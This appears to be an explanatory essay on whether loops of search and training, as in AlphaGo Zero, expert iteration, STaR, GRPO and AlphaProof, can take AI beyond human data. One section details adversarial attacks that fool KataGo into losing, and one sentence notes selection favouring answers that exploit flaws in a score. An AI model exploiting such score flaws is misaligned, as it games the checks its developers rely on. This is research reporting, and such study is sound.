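# Can repeated search and training take AI beyond its training data?

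## What the loop is and what "beyond the training data" can mean

Most current AI systems begin by imitating people. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Many game programs started the same way, with the recorded moves of strong players in place of text. This training adjusts the weights only to match more closely what people did, so one would expect the network to write or play about as well as the people it copies and no better. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warn in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that even reliable expert data may put a ceiling on the performance of systems that learn from it.

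Some programs have nevertheless surpassed every human player. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), started with random moves and only the rules, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. Its training data came from its own play instead of human games, through a loop of two alternating steps. Extra computation finds better moves than the network would pick at once, and training then teaches the network to pick those moves directly. Researchers now run versions of this loop on language models, which do start from human data. It is an open question whether the loop can make such a system better than the people who supplied the data, or even lead it to solutions that no human has found.

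### One turn of the loop, on a Hex board

Hex is a board game simple enough to show all the parts of the loop. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of six-sided cells. Black wins with an unbroken chain from the north edge to the south edge, White with one from west to east. Suppose it is Black's turn and Black's chain runs from the north edge down to the third row from the south. White's stones surround the end of the chain except for a gap of one empty cell just beneath it. A black stone in the gap would touch two empty cells on the south edge. White can fill only one of them, so Black would take the other and win. Suppose also that if Black plays anywhere else, White fills the gap and goes on to win.

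A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible next move a probability, and here the rule is a neural network. Suppose the network gives 60% to move A on the left of the board, 30% to move B, and 10% to the gap. A program that chose its move at random with these probabilities would make a losing move nine times in ten.

*Search* means spending computation on this one position before moving. The usual method for board games, Monte Carlo tree search, tries many continuations, each beginning with the move that currently has the highest score. The two main parts of the score are the move's average result so far and a bonus that is larger when the network gives the move a higher probability and shrinks each time the search tries it. The early continuations therefore mostly begin with A. They turn out badly because White replies in the gap, so A's average drops and the search shifts to B and then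 to the gap, where Black keeps winning. After 1,000 continuations, the counts might be 100 for A, 50 for B and 850 for the gap.

Dividing the counts by their total gives a new set of probabilities (10%, 5% and 85%). Training then adjusts the weights so that the network's output for this position moves towards them. If n(a) is the count for move a, N the total and p(a) the network's probability, training lowers the sum of −(n(a)/N) log p(a) over all moves. In the example, that sum starts at about 2.07 and could fall to 0.52, its value when the network's probabilities match the search's exactly. This step is called *distillation*, which means training a model to produce directly what a slower process produced. Developers do it on many thousands of positions at once, so the network learns more than the answers for individual positions. It can then give a similar double threat elsewhere on the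 board a high probability before any search has begun.

The next search starts from the improved network, so it no longer wastes its first hundred continuations on A and can use them on harder questions further down the tree. Anthony, Tian and Barber, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used this procedure for Hex and named it *expert iteration*. The search is the expert and the network is its apprentice, and a better apprentice makes the expert better. They compare it to a person whose intuition improves with study, which makes further study more effective. They say the speed of improvement depends on how much stronger the search is than the network alone and how much of that gap the next network closes. So the loop stalls if extra search stops finding better moves, or if the network can no longer learn the ones the search finds.

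The loop needs two more parts. The first is a source of positions, which in board games is *self-play*, in which the program plays against copies of itself. DeepMind (2017) describes how, in Go, each round improves the play a little, better play makes better training games, and those games make the network more accurate. The second part is a *verifier*, which decides which outcomes count as good. In Hex the rules are the verifier, since a chain either reaches the far edge or does not. For a computer program the verifier can be a suite of tests, and for a mathematical proof it can be a proof checker. Where no check is that firm, developers may use another model's judgement.

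Expert iteration is a form of *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error: a system's own attempts earn a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more probable. Reinforcement learning does not require a search tree. In a common form for language models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several attempts at the same problem, a program checks the answers, and the model is trained on the results. The repeated attempts serve the same purpose as the 1,000 continuations in Hex, though more crudely.

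### Beyond whom, or beyond what?

People who ask whether AI can go beyond its training data may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

*Beyond the demonstrators* means better than the people or systems that produced the data. Plain imitation can sometimes achieve this without a loop. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on human chess games from the website Lichess, keeping only games by players up to a certain rating. The networks received the moves and results, but not the ratings or the rules of chess. Those trained on players rated at most 1000 or 1300 played at around 1500, without any search.

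The gain comes from how the program chooses among the network's probabilities. Suppose that in some position six players in ten find the right move and the other four each make a different mistake. The network learns to give the right move a probability of 60%. A program that picks moves at random according to these probabilities is right 60% of the time, as the players were. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a program can never beat the best player in the data on average, provided all the players contribute equally in every position. A program that always plays the most probable move is right every time in this example, because it in effect takes a majority vote of the players. This doesn't help where most players make the same mistake. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did, which Zhang and colleagues connect with a lack of variety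 in the games.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran a cleaner test of the vote with fictional facts. Each of their 100 simulated sources had only a fifth of the facts right and made its own random errors on the rest, but a network trained on all of them answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. They also describe two other routes. A network can follow the sources that write most about each subject, which works if people mostly write about what they know. It can also combine facts from different sources. If one source gives a person's employer and another gives the location of that employer's offices, the network can answer a question that needs both. This last route comes close to new knowledge, though all the facts it combines were already in the data. The chess networks don't come close to new knowledge, since many people play better than 1500,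 and they didn't surpass a starting model either, because their training involved no loop.

*Beyond the starting model* means solving problems that the system, as it stood before the loop began, would not solve in any feasible number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, did this early in its training. Silver and colleagues report that in about three hours it went from random moves to playing like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. It had no demonstrators to beat, and at that stage it had found nothing that Go players did not know.

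The definition includes the word "feasible" because a random player gives every legal move some probability, so it could in principle play any game, including a perfect one. But an empty Go board has 361 points, and a random player's chance of hitting one given sequence of fifty opening moves is below one in 10^123, which is too small for it to happen in practice. It is much harder to decide what is feasible for a language model, since the starting model has already learned from a vast stock of human text and may solve a hard problem once in a thousand tries. Researchers therefore often measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, but they disagree about how to interpret it.

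*Beyond human knowledge* means finding a solution that no human had found, which requires neither skill nor training. A simple program that tests one enormous number after another will eventually print a prime that nobody has written down. A mediocre language model can do something similar if its users sample a million answers to an open problem and a reliable checker picks out the one that works. That solution is new to mathematics, but the starting model produced it, so the model has not gone beyond what it could already do. Its typical attempt may still be much worse than those of the people it learned from. The different senses of "beyond" can coincide, as when AlphaGo Zero, later in its training, came to prefer corner sequences that were previously unknown to human players.

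### Search without learning, and AI that does AI research

That sampled answer is also an example of search with fixed weights, which people easily mistake for the loop. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) separates two uses of extra computation. A company can use it at deployment, when a finished model works longer on a customer's question, or during training, when the results of the longer work go into the next model. Only the second use is part of the loop. At deployment the weights don't change, so a similar question tomorrow takes just as much computation.

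The Hex experiments give an idea of how much the difference can matter. When Anthony and colleagues doubled the number of continuations in a plain tree search, it won 56% of its games against the original version. When they instead guided the search with a network that had learned from earlier searches, it won 97%. Consulting the network made the search about twice as slow, so at the board the two improvements cost roughly the same. (The network had cost something to train, but its developers pay that once.)

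Many systems do both. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored higher on a difficult mathematics test with more reinforcement learning, and also with more computation per question. This makes impressive results hard to interpret. If a fixed model finds a new algorithm after many thousands of calls, that is good evidence for the power of search, but it takes a separate experiment to show whether training on such discoveries would produce a better model.

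The loop is also different from AI systems that do AI research. In the loop, people choose the network design, the search method and the verifier beforehand, and only the weights and the data change from one round to the next. An AI system that does research works on the procedure itself, for instance by writing faster training code or proposing a new network design. People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for both. Forethought applies it, with an "arguably", to repeated rounds of search and distillation in a language model, while others use it for AI that builds its own successors. Either can happen without the other. The Hex program improved over many rounds without an AI system doing any research, and an AI assistant could speed up the work of a laboratory whose models never train on the results of their own search.

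### Three views

Researchers disagree about how far the loop itself can go, though their views overlap. One view is that it can go beyond its training data. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating humans alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important fields, and that systems will get there by learning mainly from their own experience. A more sceptical view is that the loop only makes existing abilities more reliable, because training raises the probability of good answers that the starting model could already produce. Researchers call this effect *sharpening*. A third view is that the loop can go as far as a verifier can reliably check its answers.

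## The case from theory and from games

The argument that repeated search and training can take AI beyond its training data starts from the *policy improvement theorem*, a standard result in reinforcement learning. The theorem applies to any problem in which a policy chooses an action in each state, such as a move in each position of a game. Let V(s) be the value of state s under an old policy, meaning the average final result if that policy makes every choice from s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the average final result of taking action a in s and then following the old policy. If a new policy picks an action for which Q(s, a) is at least V(s) in every state, then the new policy's value is also at least V(s) in every state.

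The supposition covers changing a single move, and the proof extends it to the whole game by switching policies one move at a time. Say the old policy wins 40% of games from some position. By the supposition, a player who uses the new policy for one move and the old one afterwards wins at least 40%. The supposition also holds in the position after the opponent's reply, so using the new policy for a second move can't lower the chance of winning either. The same is true of every later move, so a player who uses the new policy for the whole game still wins at least 40%.

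This argument holds regardless of how good the old policy was or where it came from. If some action has a Q above V, a policy that takes it is strictly better in that state, and if no action in any state does, the policy is already optimal. A problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many ways to fix one action per state, so a loop that always switches to the best action must eventually reach optimal play. Starting from a policy copied from weak players or from a random policy, the loop would end with equally strong play. In its strongest form, the first view is that human data affects how long the loop takes but does not limit how strong the final policy can be.

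But the theorem assumes that the values are exact, that the new choice is at least as good in *every* state, and that the environment stays the same, meaning that an action in a given state always leads to the same results with the same probabilities. A Go program that learns by self-play satisfies none of these assumptions. Go has far more positions than any computer could visit, so the program estimates values from the games it has played. Its opponent is a copy of itself that changes from round to round, so a move that beats the old copy may fail against the new one. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as an approximate version of the procedure, in which tree search supplies the better choices and self-play supplies the values.

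### Expert iteration in Hex

One of the approximations is that the network never copies the search exactly. The Hex experiments by Anthony and colleagues suggest that the loop can work despite quite large copying errors. The researchers first used a plain tree search to choose moves in 100,000 positions, trying 10,000 continuations for each move. A network trained on these choices still failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time. But after training on three more batches of 100,000 moves, the network won 87 of 162 games against the same search, without looking at any continuations.

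A likely reason is that many positions have several moves of nearly equal strength, so choosing a different one often makes little difference. Training the network on how often the search tried each move, instead of only on the move it finally chose, also made the player 50 Elo points stronger, although the two methods gave almost the same prediction error. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

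The network then guided a new search, and the cycle repeated. Later networks, playing without search, were clearly stronger than the full searches from earlier in training. Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a method that uses no search and makes moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. Both started from the same network, but expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level. Its results varied little over five training runs.

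In the final test, a program that had started with only the rules played MoHex 1.0, the latest public version of a program that had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. MoHex includes a complex hand-written algorithm that proves certain moves inferior and removes them from its search. The self-taught program won 75% of games when both programs searched 10,000 continuations per move, and 59% when MoHex searched ten times as many. The games were on a small 9×9 board and involved no human players.

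### AlphaGo Zero step by step

AlphaGo Zero has one network, which takes as input the current board position, the seven positions before it and the colour of the player to move. It has two outputs. One is a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points and a pass). The other is a number v between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), which estimates the result for the player to move. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

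For every move in a training game, the program runs a tree search with 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. As in the Hex example, each continuation follows the moves with the highest scores. The score of move a in position s is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves. Q(s, a) is now the average of the network's estimates over those tries (zero for an untried move), and the constant c controls how widely the search explores. When a continuation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there.

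Under this formula, the search depends heavily on the network's first guess. Suppose a favourite move has P = 0.5, an untried move has P = 0.01, and the favourite's average result stays at zero. The search turns to the untried move once 0.5/(1 + N) falls below 0.01, which happens after 50 tries of the favourite. If the untried move has P = 0.0001, this takes 5,000 tries, and the search has only 1,600. To keep the program from permanently overlooking such moves, Silver and colleagues give a quarter of the probability at the start of each search to randomly drawn moves. If one of these moves turns out well, the search tries it more often, and training then raises its probability.

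The program chooses its move from the counts. For the first 30 moves of a game it draws at random in proportion to them, which keeps the games varied, and after that it always plays the most-tried move. The rules decide the winner at the end, which gives every position in the game a result z of +1 or −1 for the player to move. Training then adjusts the weights θ to lower

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c′‖θ‖²

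The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π, as in Hex. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its data.

After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best version so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55%. The best version then plays another 25,000 games against itself, and these are added to the training data. No theorem guarantees that an approximate round of search and training improves play, and the 400-game test partly makes up for this by measuring whether it did.

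Silver and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice. The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in games with two hours of thinking time per player, using 4 of Google's TPU chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48. The second run, with a network twice as deep, took about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then rated the resulting program in a tournament with five seconds per move.

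| Program | Learned from human games? | Earlier results | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | | 3,055 |

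In a separate match with longer thinking time, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games, so the result suggests that human data was no advantage in the end. But Master also relied on hand-made features of the position, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of human data. In a cleaner comparison, a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's was trained only to predict moves from human games. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did (54% against 49%), but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

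Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating falls by 2,130 points, to about the level of AlphaGo Fan and almost 700 points below AlphaGo Lee. So the loop produced a strong network, but the network still needed search to play at a superhuman level.

In both runs, the learning curve also rose steeply at first and then flattened. The table shows that even at the end, the search chose far better moves than the network. This suggests that the network could no longer learn the moves the search found, although the search had more time per move in the tournament than in training. The deeper network was stronger, which fits this explanation, but it also trained for much longer.

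### Short of perfect, but above human play

AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi as well as Go. Training took a lot of compute. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) reports roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours for Go, where every training game starts from an empty board and games often last more than 250 moves.

A flat learning curve could also mean that a program has come close to perfect play. Nobody can check this in Go or chess, so Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on two games that a solver can solve exactly. In 60 full games of Connect Four, the program chose a move with the solver's top score 79% of the time, but it made at least one mistake in every game. The solver scores a quick win higher than a slow one, so some of these mistakes may have been harmless, but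 the program also repeatedly gave up winning positions.

The other game was Chomp, in which players take turns biting off the lower right part of a rectangular grid and whoever has to eat the poisoned upper left corner loses. On square boards, where a simple mirroring strategy wins, the program matched the solver on every winning turn in the games that Kong and colleagues show. On a 10×11 board it matched the solver only 47% of the time and went wrong on the first move of every game. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's answers to the training, the program played all 60 games on that board perfectly. The network could evidently represent perfect play there, but self-play had not found it. The study was small, with three training runs per setting, and more computation might have helped. Still, the results suggest that self-play can settle well short of the optimum that the exact procedure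 would reach.

An imperfect program can still go beyond human knowledge if it has ideas that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero's chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns associated with its plans, using the search tree as well as the network. They kept a pattern only if it carried information missing from the network's activity on human games, and only if a second network could learn it and use it to choose moves. They then turned the remaining patterns into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters.

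In one of these positions, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the h-file with a rook and continue their attack on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side, which according to its search is the only way to keep the advantage. After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, all four grandmasters got better at finding its choices. Four players are a small sample, and human games don't record everything that people know about chess. But the result suggests that self-play had produced ideas general enough for experts to learn and apply in other positions.

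### How quickly gains could compound

The loop also works with a much simpler kind of search, sampling several complete answers and keeping the best. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to directly produce answers like those this selection would pick. With this method, researchers can calculate how quickly the gains could add up.

Suppose a score ranks every answer a model could give to a problem, with no ties. Let F be the probability that a single sample falls short of the best answer. The best of 16 samples falls short only if all 16 do, which has probability F^16. If training makes the model reproduce the distribution of these best-of-16 answers exactly, each new sample falls short with probability F^16, and the best of 16 new samples falls short with probability (F^16)^16, or F^256. In general, k rounds with 16 samples each are equivalent to taking the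 best of 16^k samples from the original model.

Now suppose the best answer starts with a probability of one in a million. One round raises it to about 16 in a million, three rounds to 0.4%, and four to 6%. After five rounds, which are equivalent to 1,048,576 samples from the original model, the trained model gives this answer 65% of the time.

This is only arithmetic, and it depends heavily on the assumption of perfect copying. In the first round, training has to raise the probability of an answer that the training data will almost certainly not contain. If the developers draw 16 samples a thousand times and train on the thousand winners, the chance that the best answer is among them is 1.6%. If it is missing, nothing in the data directly makes it more probable, and training may even make it less probable by shifting probability to the winners. The formula ignores this problem, so its results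 soon become hard to believe. For example, it implies that an answer with a starting probability of one in 10^30 would need only 25 rounds.

Real training therefore needs a score that ranks failures, although with perfect copying a pass-or-fail check would compound just as fast. With limited data, a pass-or-fail check gives no guidance when all 16 samples fail, whereas a graded score can still pick out the least bad one. Training on that answer helps if whatever makes it better than the other failures also makes a success more likely. A program that passes seven of ten tests may be close to passing all ten, or it may rely on an approach that can't pass the rest. The search in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) uses both kinds of check. It simulates 100 candidate actions, discards those that fail, and ranks the rest by their reward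 and a network's estimate of what will follow. If all 100 fail, the episode fails.

The score must also be right. Sessa and colleagues prefer many rounds with few samples. Twenty rounds with two samples each are equivalent to the same 1,048,576 original samples. They prefer this partly because selecting from a large number of samples makes errors in the estimated ranking more serious and can favour answers that exploit flaws in the score. And the starting probability must be above zero, because no number of rounds can raise the probability of an answer the model can never produce. Language models formally give every possible text some probability, so in practice the difficulty is with answers too rare to appear in any feasible number of samples.

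AlphaGo Zero started from random play, which almost never produces a whole game of good moves. It didn't need to sample such a game to learn, because its tree search compares moves at each position, so the program can improve each move separately. It also played against a copy of itself, so every game had a winner even when both sides played badly. These results let the program rank poor play from the start of training.

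### Whether games are special

An obvious objection is that these advantages make games unusually well suited to the loop. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that was built into AlphaGo Zero. It had the complete rules, which it used to generate legal moves, simulate their consequences and score finished games. Its network design matched the grid of the board, and its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. Few real problems have rules this exact or allow a system to try thousands of actions per second without risk.

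Self-play also provides the tasks a learner needs, neither hopeless nor trivial, because the opponent is equally strong at every stage. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes this as a natural curriculum, with examples that run from easy to hard. Mathematical problems don't automatically become harder as a system improves, so developers have to find or generate suitable ones.

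Repeated search and training also seems to work without an opponent. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) applied repeated search and distillation to the task of moving several objects into a required arrangement. On test problems kept out of training, the policy's success rate without search rose from 13.3% to 20.0% after one round and to 46.7% after two. The network that estimates the value of actions also improved. With the policy unchanged, replacing the first round's value network with the second's raised success from 40.0% to 66.7%. These rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests a small set of test problems, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

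Exact and fast evaluation is harder to do without. The argument for compounding depends on many attempts and a reliable way to compare them, and a system that must wait weeks for the result of a real-world trial has neither. Mathematics and programming come closest to games because a computer can quickly check a formal proof or run a program. Developers have mainly used these two fields to try to repeat the success in games with language models.

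### Weaknesses of superhuman Go programs

Even in Go, where conditions are close to ideal, repeated search and training has left surprising gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. These adversaries had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to its weights. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early and lose on points, but a simple extra rule stopped this. A second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

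Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play, and still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances was above 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. The adversary is a weak Go player and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

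The assumptions of the policy improvement theorem help explain how this can happen. The theorem requires correct values in every state, but self-play only corrects the values of positions that come up when the program plays itself. Such rings were presumably rare in KataGo's own games, so its value estimates for positions containing them could stay badly wrong while its ordinary play kept improving.

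In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 continuations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others against newly trained adversaries. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

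| Repair | Type of new attack | Defender's continuations per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, network of December 2023 | Sacrifice trick | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, network of May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
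| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs increased the computation needed to find an attack, and more search often helped the defender. *Beyond the Board* (2024), which describes the same research, reports that the ring attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when that network searched 65,536 continuations. The attack that won 81% after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 continuations. But Tseng and colleagues found a working attack against every repaired program. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so collecting enough attacks to cover every variant would take a lot of computation.

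The vision transformer's failure is also evidence that the convolutional design was not to blame. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits has little reason to explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead.

These weaknesses limit what "superhuman" can mean here. The programs beat any human who plays ordinary Go, yet they can lose to a person who knows how to exploit them. That is a serious problem for anyone who needs a reliable system, but it doesn't show that the loop fails to get past human play. A similar loop produced the adversaries. It used AlphaZero-style search and training, with KataGo as the opponent instead of a copy of the adversary. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had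 exploited these weaknesses before.

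## The case that language models can improve in the same way

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2017) described AlphaGo Zero's training loop in terms general enough to cover language. *Amplification* means calling a fast policy many times to reach a better judgement than a single call would give. *Distillation* then trains the policy to reach that judgement in a single call, and the two steps repeat. In Go, amplification is tree search. For a system that answers questions, it could mean breaking a question into parts, answering each separately and combining the results. Christiano was mainly interested in safety, and hoped that a system with acceptable aims would keep them if it became more capable by learning from longer versions of its own thinking.

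Suppose a model can multiply only one-digit numbers in a single step. It can still work out 47 × 36 by adding 40 × 30, 40 × 6, 7 × 30 and 7 × 6. Training on many such answers, all of which it worked out itself, teaches it to multiply two-digit numbers in one step. It can then split a product of four-digit numbers into four products of two-digit numbers, and train on those answers too. After two rounds, the model does in one step what would have taken the starting model sixteen one-digit multiplications.

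In the same example, errors can compound as the loop repeats. If the model gets each one-digit product right 99% of the time, it gets all four right 96% of the time. If training copies the answers, mistakes included, the model will get 85% of four-digit products right and only 53% of eight-digit ones. These figures assume that the errors are independent and the additions are perfect. AlphaGo Zero had some protection against this problem, because the rules decided the winner of every training game and the results kept correcting the network's estimates.

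Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection in a reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tree search is an algorithm that people understand and that can build on its own earlier results. He imagined instead a network that improves its chosen Go move by repeating some internal computation, but only up to a point. Training a second network to produce the improved move directly gains nothing once further repetition stops helping, and without an outside score nobody can tell whether later rounds are better or worse. One commenter under Christiano's essay granted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general. So the argument depends on whether language models have an amplification step that keeps working as they improve.

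### Long reasoning as the search step

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 suggested an obvious way that language models might improve like this. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's essay on inference scaling, described the procedure in February 2025. Developers start with an ordinary language model such as GPT-4o and let it reason at length before answering. They then train a new model to give the same final answers without the long reasoning. If this works, the new model is more capable than GPT-4o at the same cost per answer, and developers can let it reason at length to produce training data for the next round.

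Ord also estimates, as a rule of thumb, that spending ten times as much computation on reasoning per answer improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training, the initial training on human text. Spending 100 times as much would then match about a 25-fold increase. If distillation kept the entire gain, each such round would improve the model as much as that 25-fold increase in pre-training. It would probably keep less, since AlphaGo Zero's network alone remained far weaker than the network combined with search.

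Ord presents all this as a possibility. He writes that the loop may plateau quickly, that each new model may need many more parameters than the last, and that the rounds may be too slow or too numerous. Even if none of this happens, the engineering could take years. He takes the idea seriously mainly because a small team used this method to get AlphaGo Zero far beyond earlier programs. He also expects that a round could take much less time than the wait between major pre-training runs.

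Some industry observers went further in early 2025, after suggestions that OpenAI had trained its o3 model on many runs of o1. They argued that a reasoning model's main purpose is to produce training data, and that answering customers' questions is secondary. When such a model reaches a correct answer after many dead ends, its developer can remove them and train the next model on the clean solution. The next model reaches such answers sooner, so its own long attempts can solve harder problems. As in the Hex experiments, improving the model should help more than searching longer with the same model.

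On this view, a company might keep its strongest models private and sell only cheaper models distilled from them. But OpenAI had not published how it trained o3, so the main evidence for the argument was how quickly its models were improving. Critics also asked how a developer would recognise a correct answer outside mathematics and programming.

Silver and Sutton argue more broadly that human data in mathematics, coding and science is nearly exhausted as a source of progress, because models have already learned from most of the good sources or soon will. They think future systems should learn from long streams of experience instead of short, separate conversations, with rewards that come from the environment, such as an exam result or a measured heart rate. A person who scores a proposal before anyone has tried it can reward only ideas they recognise as good, which limits the system to what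 its judges understand. Silver and Sutton's case is mostly a forecast, though, and its strongest evidence comes from games and mathematics.

### Training on reasoning that works

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues built an early version of the loop for language models in 2022. Their method, STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), starts from a set of questions with known answers and a few examples of written reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for every question, and the developers keep only the attempts that end in the right answer. For the questions it got wrong, they give the model the correct answer and have it write reasoning that leads there. They remove this hint before training, so the example looks like an unaided solution. They train the original model on everything they kept, use the newly trained model to write new attempts, and repeat.

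On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model with 6 billion weights scored 72.5% when trained with STaR, compared with 60.0% when trained to answer directly. But each question has five options, so the model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning or a lucky guess, and STaR then trains it on that reasoning too.

Later systems also learn from failed attempts. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) applies it to formal mathematics. For each statement, the model writes a group of complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and the checker's verdicts supply the rewards. If attempt i earns reward r(i), its *advantage* is

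A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38, so rare successes get more weight.

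If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, this happens to 92% of groups. GRPO also limits how far one group can change the model. In a typical setting, a successful attempt stops raising the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) once that probability has risen by 20%.

The best-known early result of this method is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. Simple rules checked the final answers and the format. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, training raised the model's success rate on single attempts from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the trained model answered each problem 64 times, its most common answer was right 86.7% of the time. Its reasoning also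 became much longer, and it began to check and revise its own work without being taught to.

This score is no longer remarkable. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.1% on the same test for Qwen3-8B, which has about one eightieth as many weights. The original rise also doesn't show how much the loop can add, because a starting model that succeeds in 15.6% of single attempts may solve many more of the problems with more tries.

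Unlike the training Ord proposes, R1-Zero's training never taught the model to skip the reasoning. AlphaZero's search algorithm stays the same throughout training, and the network learns only the search's conclusions. R1-Zero learns to produce the reasoning as well, so training can improve the search method itself. However, the improved model still needs long reasoning for every answer, which makes it more expensive to run.

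### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero in mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pre-trained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proof checker is as strict as the rules of Go.

*AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, explains how AlphaProof treats proving a statement as a game. A position is an unfinished proof, and a move is a *tactic*, a command such as "use induction" that changes what remains to prove. The system wins when nothing remains. Tree search explores sequences of tactics much as it explores moves in Go, but some tactics split a problem into several parts that all need a proof. Induction, for example, requires proving that a property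 holds for the first number and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. AlphaProof gives such a position the value of its hardest part, because an average would make the position look too promising when one part is easy and another hopeless.

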